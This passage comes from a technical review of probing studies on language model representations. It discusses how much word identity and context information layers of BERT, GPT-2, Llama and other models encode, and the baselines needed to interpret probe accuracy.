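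Each task has 4,000 training and 1,000 test sentences. Klafka and Ettinger balanced the answers and chose the words so that no word other than the one in question revealed the answer. For example, they used only past-tense verbs in the task on subject number, because a present-tense verb such as "questions" would reveal a singular subject. As intended, GloVe vectors scored at chance for every word except the one in question. The baseline for those other words is therefore chance, and any accuracy clearly above 50% comes from information in the rest of the sentence.

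All three models stored a lot of information about other words:

- **GPT** encoded the subject's number, gender and animacy almost perfectly on every later word. On earlier words it was at chance, as it must be for a left-to-right model. Oddly, its vector for the object contained more information about the subject than about the object itself.
- **BERT** encoded the number and animacy of both nouns strongly across the sentence but gave much less weight to gender. A probe could identify the subject's gender from other words' vectors only about 75% of the time.
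- **ELMo** was similar to BERT on number, but it encoded the subject's gender strongly on the verb and the words after it.

The results hardly changed when Klafka and Ettinger put more words between the subject and the rest of the sentence, as in "the lawyer who was hungry found the angry and competent judge". The main exception was ELMo, whose vector for the object contained less information about the subject's number.

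The probe might have been identifying the neighbouring noun and applying the label learned for it, in which case the result could still depend on word identity. A further task suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. When the probe classified the subject as one of 30 possible nouns, its accuracy was far above chance but well below 100%, whereas its accuracy on number was often nearly perfect.

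The test shows that a word's vector contains information about neighbouring words, but not that it represents their grammatical relation. The subject is always the second word, even in the longer sentences, so the probe can succeed without distinguishing the subject from other nouns. The results are also compatible with the looser form of the context-only hypothesis.

#### Larger models that use both directions

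*Learning to Look at the Other Side* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) applies the same test to two Llama models, with 1.3 and 7 billion parameters. It compares the ordinary models, which process text from left to right, with versions given extra training to use the words on both sides. Some versions were also trained with contrastive learning, which trains a model to give similar vectors to sentences that should match and different vectors to the rest.

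The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of a probe that predicted from each word's vector whether the subject was animate. The Llama rows are for the smaller model.

| Vectors | "The" | Subject | Verb | "the" | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, each word on its own | 48.2 | 100 | 49.1 | 48.2 | 49.9 |
| Llama, left to right | 54.7 | 100 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 94.3 |
| Llama, both directions | 97.6 | 97.6 | 91.6 | 82.6 | 76.6 |
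| Llama, both directions and contrastive learning | 99.5 | 100 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 95.7 |
| BERT-base | 94.2 | 100 | 96.6 | 94.4 | 94.4 |

The first row confirms that the words alone don't help. When Feng and colleagues gave the models one word at a time, the probe scored between 48% and 54% on every task, except when it received the word in question.

Access to both directions raised accuracy on the first word from 54.7% to 97.6%, because its vector could now include information about the subject. But accuracy on the object fell from 94.3% to 76.6%, so the model became worse at preserving information about earlier words. Contrastive learning recovered most of this loss. The larger model showed the same pattern, but its accuracy on the object fell less, from 96.2% to 89.7%.

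A tagging score could easily have hidden this trade-off. The paper that introduced the extra training had reported that it improved part-of-speech tagging, where the word gives most of the information needed and losing some distant context does little harm.

Feng and colleagues also tested properties of the probed word itself, and the word-only score was again high for these. One task was to decide whether a verb describes an event with a natural end point. With BERT-base, the probe was right 74.8% of the time when the model received only the verb and 82.9% of the time when it received the whole sentence.

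### Unseen words and rare tags

New test sentences take work to produce and may contain errors. It is simpler to split an existing corpus so that the training examples don't reveal the test answers. One option is to keep every test word out of the training set, as Immer and colleagues did when they compared BERT and fastText. This rules out memorisation, but the word can still help predict the answer, because a static embedding places an unseen noun near other nouns.

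A stricter option is to test words on tags they don't usually have. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2021), in *Test Harder than You Train*, divided tagged English web text into easy and hard examples. A token is easy if it has its word's most frequent tag in the training data, and hard if it doesn't. They then trained a small probe on BERT-base in three ways:

1. In the standard test, the probe trains and is scored on all examples.
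2. In the control test, it trains on all examples but is scored only on hard ones.
3. In the extrapolation test, it trains only on easy examples and is scored only on hard ones.

The extrapolation test heavily penalises memorisation. Each word has only one tag during training, so a probe can get every training example right by memorising that tag. At test time, the familiar words have different tags, so a word-only probe that had memorised its training data perfectly would score zero on them, compared with about 90% on ordinary text. A probe can do well only if it has learned to recognise a verb from the vector even when the word was always a noun in training.

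Accuracy was 11 to 35 points lower in the control test than in the standard test, depending on the layer, and 23 to 42 points lower in the extrapolation test. Probes on the early layers did worst, while those on the later layers were much better at predicting unusual tags. Kunz and Kuhlmann conclude that a probe on the early layers relies heavily on the particular word, and that the later layers contain information that generalises better.

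The hard examples include both familiar words with unusual tags and all words that never occurred in the training data. There were probably many unseen words, since the training set had only 1,000 sentences. An unseen word may have its usual tag in the test, and a probe can often guess that tag from similar words without using the sentence. The published scores combine the two groups, so they don't show how well the probe handled familiar words with unusual tags, such as "love" as a verb. Scoring the two groups separately would show this.

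A low extrapolation score also doesn't prove that the vectors lack the information. In the training examples, the word and the context lead to the same answer, so training doesn't favor using the context over the word. Kunz and Kuhlmann acknowledge this but consider it the smaller risk, because ordinary probing is more likely to overestimate the knowledge in the vectors than to underestimate it.

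They applied the same idea to dependency labels, using distance instead of rare tags. A probe trained only on links between neighbouring words correctly labelled at most 46% of links longer than four words. Adding training links of length two raised this to 62%, and training on links of all lengths raised it to 85%. The vectors therefore contain information about long links that a probe doesn't learn to use from short ones. Part of the difference may arise because relations between clauses rarely join neighbouring words, so a probe trained on short links has too few examples of those labels to learn them.

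## How much word identity remains in the deeper layers of language models

Kunz and Kuhlmann found that probes on BERT's later layers handled unusual tags better than probes on its early layers, perhaps because the word is harder to identify in the later layers. However, a linear probe on the last layer of BERT-base can identify the base form (such as "walk" for "walked") of 51% of English words, out of thousands of candidates. On the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, it can identify 75%. A probe on a deep layer can therefore still use the word as a shortcut, though less reliably than near the input.

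### Self-similarity in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2

An early attempt to measure this compared vectors directly, without training a probe. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, took words that occurred in at least five different contexts and ran the sentences through ELMo, BERT-base and GPT-2. A word's self-similarity in a layer is the average cosine similarity between its vectors in n different contexts:

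SelfSim(w) = 1/(n² − n) · Σ_j Σ_k≠j cos(v_j, v_k)

Here v_j is the vector of the word's j-th occurrence. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. A static embedding has a self-similarity of 1, and the more a word's vector in a layer varies with the sentence, the lower its self-similarity.

Raw self-similarity can be misleading because the vectors of all words often point in similar directions, a property called anisotropy. In GPT-2's layers 2 to 8, two random words have an average similarity of about 0.6, and in the last layer it is almost 1. Feng and colleagues found that the vectors of Llama models are anisotropic too. A self-similarity of 0.95 is weak evidence that a layer preserves word identity if unrelated words score 0.99, so Ethayarajh subtracted the average similarity of random words in the same layer.

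The adjusted self-similarity fell with depth in all three models. In GPT-2's last layer it was close to zero, so two occurrences of a word were hardly more alike than two random words. Words such as "the", "of" and "and" had some of the lowest scores, although they have few meanings. The variety of sentences a word appears in seems to affect its score more than the number of senses it has.

#### How much a static vector could explain

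Ethayarajh also asked how well a single static vector could replace all of a word's contextual vectors. The measure, maximum explainable variance, is the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along the best single direction:

MEV(w) = σ₁² / Σ_i σ_i²

The σ_i are the singular values of the matrix whose rows are the word's vectors. After an adjustment for anisotropy, the average was below 5% in every layer of all three models. Without the adjustment, it was still below 5% for ELMo and BERT, but about 30% for layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2. Ethayarajh concluded that static embeddings would be a poor replacement for contextual ones.

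Taken literally, the 5% figure would leave a probe very little information about word identity. However, the published figures are hard to reconcile with the formula. For vectors of equal length, the formula's result is always at least their average cosine similarity. In GPT-2's layers 2 to 8, random words have an average cosine similarity of about 0.6, and occurrences of the same word are more similar than that, so the unadjusted share should be above 60%.

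The most likely explanation is that the calculation measured variation around each word's average vector. For example, the static vector (10, 0) accounts for 99% of the squared length of the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1), but none of their variation around their average, because it is their average. The 5% may therefore describe how a word's vectors differ from each other and leave out what they have in common.

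Even near the top of BERT, a word's vectors from different contexts share information about its meaning. In *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing*, Zhao, Dufter and colleagues (2020) averaged each word's BERT vectors across many contexts to get one static vector per word. They trained probes to predict which of 34 semantic classes, such as food or location, the word could belong to. Averages from a layer near the top of BERT did better than every other static embedding they tested, including GloVe and fastText.

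Cosine similarity is also an unreliable measure in deep layers. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that between one and five of the 768 dimensions dominate the measure in the later layers of BERT, GPT-2 and two other models. When they removed one dimension from BERT's layer 11, the resulting similarities explained less than 5% of the variance in the original ones. They also repeated Ethayarajh's analyses without the dominant dimensions and found the results extremely sensitive to their removal.

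The dominant dimensions correlate strongly with a token's position and with punctuation, so a low self-similarity may reflect those factors more than the word itself. When Timkey and van Schijndel rescaled every dimension to the same mean and spread, the later layers no longer seemed worse than the early ones at matching human judgements of word similarity. A trained probe can do something similar by giving the dominant dimensions little weight.

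### Probing each layer for the base word

*Model Internal Sleuthing* probed 25 models in six languages. At each layer, it trained separate probes to predict a word's base form and its inflection, such as plural or past tense. For each task, it used both a linear probe and one with a hidden layer of 64 units. The table gives the linear probe's percentage accuracy on English base forms at five depths.

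| Model | Layer zero | 25% | 50% | 75% | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 85.8 | 77.3 | 66.5 | 56.4 | 50.7 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 91.4 | 80.5 | 67.3 | 48.2 | 30.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 90.6 | 82.7 | 73.7 | 69.0 | 60.9 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 98.0 | 92.8 | 86.5 | 82.9 | 77.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 94.4 | 81.7 | 69.4 | 79.2 | 72.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.6 | 95.2 | 76.9 | 80.8 | 78.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.4 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 81.6 | 74.9 |

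BERT and DeBERTa, which use the words on both sides of each word, lose the most word identity. A linear probe can still identify 61% to 78% of base forms from the last layer of the causal models. Probe accuracy on inflection hardly changes with depth, staying above 91% for all seven models at all five depths.

The researchers conclude that inflection stays easy to read from the models' representations, while word identity becomes harder to read in deeper layers. They acknowledge that identifying the base form is the harder task, since the English data has 7,848 base forms but only eight inflections, and rare words account for many of the errors. This could explain why base forms score lower overall, but it can't easily explain why they score lower in deep layers than in early ones, because the words and labels are the same at every layer.

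The same study gives a good reason not to judge word identity by shares of variance. In the middle of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a single direction accounts for at least 90% of the variance because a few dimensions have very large values, but a linear probe on that layer still identifies 61% of base forms.

#### Whether the word becomes non-linear

The researchers also conclude that word identity is encoded increasingly non-linearly with depth. BERT-base fits this description, as the probe with a hidden layer outscores the linear probe by 4.8 points at layer zero and by 12.2 points at the last layer.

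Llama-3.1-8B is an exception. At its last layer, the probe with a hidden layer identifies only 57% of base forms, compared with 75% for the linear probe. This may be because the hidden layer compresses the input to 64 numbers before the probe chooses among thousands of words, whereas the linear probe has no such bottleneck. A wider hidden layer would be a fairer test of how much word identity is present in a form that a linear probe can't read.

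#### Random labels at different depths

If a probe can predict a word's base form from a layer, the word's identity is available in that layer. Hewitt and Liang's random labels test whether a probe for another property could use that identity. The researchers trained the same probes on such labels and published the difference between the real and random scores, so the random scores can be calculated.

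| Linear probe | Inflection: layer zero | Last layer | Random labels: layer zero | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 93.4 | 95.1 | 58.6 | 34.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.2 | 96.2 | 87.1 | 46.5 |

In Llama's last layer, the probe can memorise far fewer labels than at layer zero but predicts inflection better, so it can't be relying only on recognising each word form and recalling its label. At layer zero, the scores for inflection and random labels are so close that memorisation could account for most of the inflection score.

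Training, like depth, makes a word's base form harder to recover. In both OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B, probes identified base forms most easily at earlier training checkpoints.

### Matching tokens to the input embeddings

Accuracy on base forms recovers somewhat after the middle of the network in Gemma and Qwen, and slightly in Llama. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* reports a similar curve from a different kind of probe. It covers pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, and two embedding models, which are trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings.

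The probe predicts the exact input token. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix W, adds a constant vector, and picks the token whose input embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the result. W starts as the identity matrix, so at layer zero the probe should be right before any training, because it compares each embedding with itself. For deeper layers it learns to map the vectors back towards the input embeddings, with a small penalty for moving W away from the identity.

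The probe learns one transformation for the whole vocabulary, so it can identify a token that never occurred in its training data. A classifier with a separate output for each word can't do this, and its errors on rare words partly reflect a lack of examples. But the penalty on W is very weak, so W may end up far from the identity.

Accuracy was high in the earliest layers and lowest across roughly the middle half of the network. It then partly recovered before falling again near the output. The researchers conclude that models don't progress smoothly from words to meaning.

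In both studies, word identity is easiest to decode near the input and becomes harder to decode in the last layers. Both also found that it becomes harder to decode in Gemma's middle layers and then easier again, although one study used Gemma 2 and the other Gemma 3. BERT, DeBERTa, GPT-2 and Pythia show no such recovery at the depths in the table, so a steady decline describes them better. Neither study establishes why some models recover.

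#### Hard to read but still influential

A layer can still reflect the words even when its token score is low. The lexicality study also compared the vectors of sentences or phrases. For example, "Justin Fleming was originally from" should be closer to "Justin Fleming was native to" than to "Andrew Durante is originally from". Models often placed the texts with shared words closer together, and these errors were most frequent in the middle layers, where the token probe did worst.

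This matters for tools that rely on contextual vectors, such as BERTScore, which uses them to compare a summary with a reference text. In 64% of cases, a text that reused the right words but was not a summary scored at least as high as the real summary.

Words become harder for a simple probe to read in deeper layers, as the part-of-speech curves for ELMo and RoBERTa also suggest. But a lower probe score does not mean that the model has discarded the word. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that, by Nikolaou and colleagues' proof, only one text could have produced a given set of last-layer vectors in GPT-2.

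### What layer zero contains when a model splits words

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, a probe on Qwen2.5-7B correctly identifies more words' base forms a quarter of the way up the network than at layer zero. This is probably due to the "corkscrew" problem, since the paper also represents each word by the vector of its last piece.

In the English data, BERT splits 7% of words, Gemma 17%, and Llama and Qwen 36%. The effect is much clearer in Russian. The table shows the percent accuracy of linear probes on Qwen and on Goldfish, a small model trained only on Russian.

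| Russian | Base form: layer zero | 25% depth | Inflection: layer zero | Best depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfish | 89.6 | 85.4 | 93.2 | 97.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.5 | 96.0 | 85.0 | 97.7 |

Qwen's low score at layer zero suggests that its tokenizer splits many Russian words, and that the last piece often doesn't identify the base form. Inflection scores are less affected because Russian usually marks inflection at the end of the word, in the piece the probe receives.

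The two models' best inflection scores are almost the same, but Qwen gains 12.7 points over layer zero and Goldfish only 4.3. Most of this difference probably comes from Qwen joining the pieces of a word, which requires no information from other words, so the larger gain is not good evidence that Qwen makes much more use of the sentence.

Models can rebuild words from their individual characters. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) gave three models text split into single characters, then looked for the text's ordinary tokens in the models' vectors. At the best layer, it recovered between 51% and 97% of them, depending on the model and dataset.

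#### Choosing a fairer word-only vector

Averaging the vectors of a word's pieces includes the whole word in the baseline, but the average isn't the same as a vector for the word itself. BERT splits "glutamate" into "g", "lu", "tama" and "te", which reveal little about its meaning separately. *Model Internal Sleuthing* found that whole-word embeddings did much better than averages of their pieces on analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen".

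A stronger option is to run each word through the model by itself, as Feng and colleagues did for their word-only scores. The model can then combine the word's pieces, but it has no sentence context. Any gain over this baseline should come from the other words in the sentence. However, models rarely process isolated words in training, so their vectors for such words may be unusual.

#### Position vectors

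Layer zero can be stronger than a word-only baseline should be because it may also contain position information. BERT and GPT-2 add a position vector to each token's embedding before the first layer. If the researcher takes layer zero after this step, "the" has a different vector at the start of a sentence than in the middle.

Whether the baseline includes word positions matters most when probing for dependency links. A researcher can use the embedding table without positions to measure the effect of the word alone, or add positions to both sides of the comparison to control for them.

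The name "layer 0" can be confusing. Ethayarajh uses it for the input layer. Zhao and colleagues also report scores for a BERT "layer 0", but they explain its results by its attention heads and number the top of the 12 layers 11, so it appears to be the first contextual layer. They call the input embeddings BERTw. Probes using these embeddings predicted semantic classes about as well as probes using GloVe and fastText.

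### An emotion probe with two word-only baselines

The same comparisons work for labels unrelated to grammar, such as the emotions probed in *From Encoding to Generation*. The researchers ran Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 4,000 short descriptions of situations, 400 for each of ten emotions. They averaged the vectors of all the tokens in each text at a given layer and trained a linear probe to predict the emotion from that average. They chose layer 11 using only the training texts, then tested the probe on the 800 held-out texts.

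The probe was compared with two baselines that ignore word order. One was the same kind of probe applied to the model's token embeddings. The other used TF-IDF, which gives a word more weight the more often it occurs in the text and the fewer other texts contain it.

| Input | Accuracy (%) | Layer 11's gain over it | Error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 10.0 | 53.6 | 60% |
| Token embeddings | 54.5 | 9.1 | 20% |
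| TF-IDF word counts | 54.6 | 9.0 | 20% |
| Layer 11 | 63.6 | | |

The probe does much better than chance, but it gets only 72 more of the 800 test texts right than word counts do. That is a gain of 9 percentage points, or 20% fewer errors. With a test set of this size, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 14 points.

The agreement between the two baselines makes the result more convincing. Both score each emotion by adding up a fixed contribution from each word, so neither can distinguish "not afraid" from the same two words in separate parts of the text. The gain at layer 11 must therefore involve something beyond such a sum, unless it comes from differences in how well the probes learned.

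The gain could still come from something simple, such as recognising a two-word phrase. One text labelled "devastated" reads "Passing of my mother". "Passing" could also refer to an exam, so the words are more informative together than separately. A baseline that counts pairs of neighbouring words would show how much of the gain comes from short phrases.

The comparison supports the claim that a linear probe can predict emotion better from layer 11 than from the words taken one by one. The researchers didn't test the two inputs together, so we can't conclude that words account for 54.6 of the 63.6 points and context for the other 9.

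The labels limit how high any score can go. "A tornado came through my area last week" has the label "terrified", but "afraid" would be just as reasonable. Classifiers trained to separate only these two emotions got 61.4% right using word counts and 60.3% using the model's vectors, where guessing would get 50%. For "furious" and "grateful", word counts got 87.5% right and the model's vectors 98.0%, which is 84% fewer errors. The overall error reduction of 20% therefore combines pairs of emotions that context separates almost perfectly with pairs where it doesn't help.
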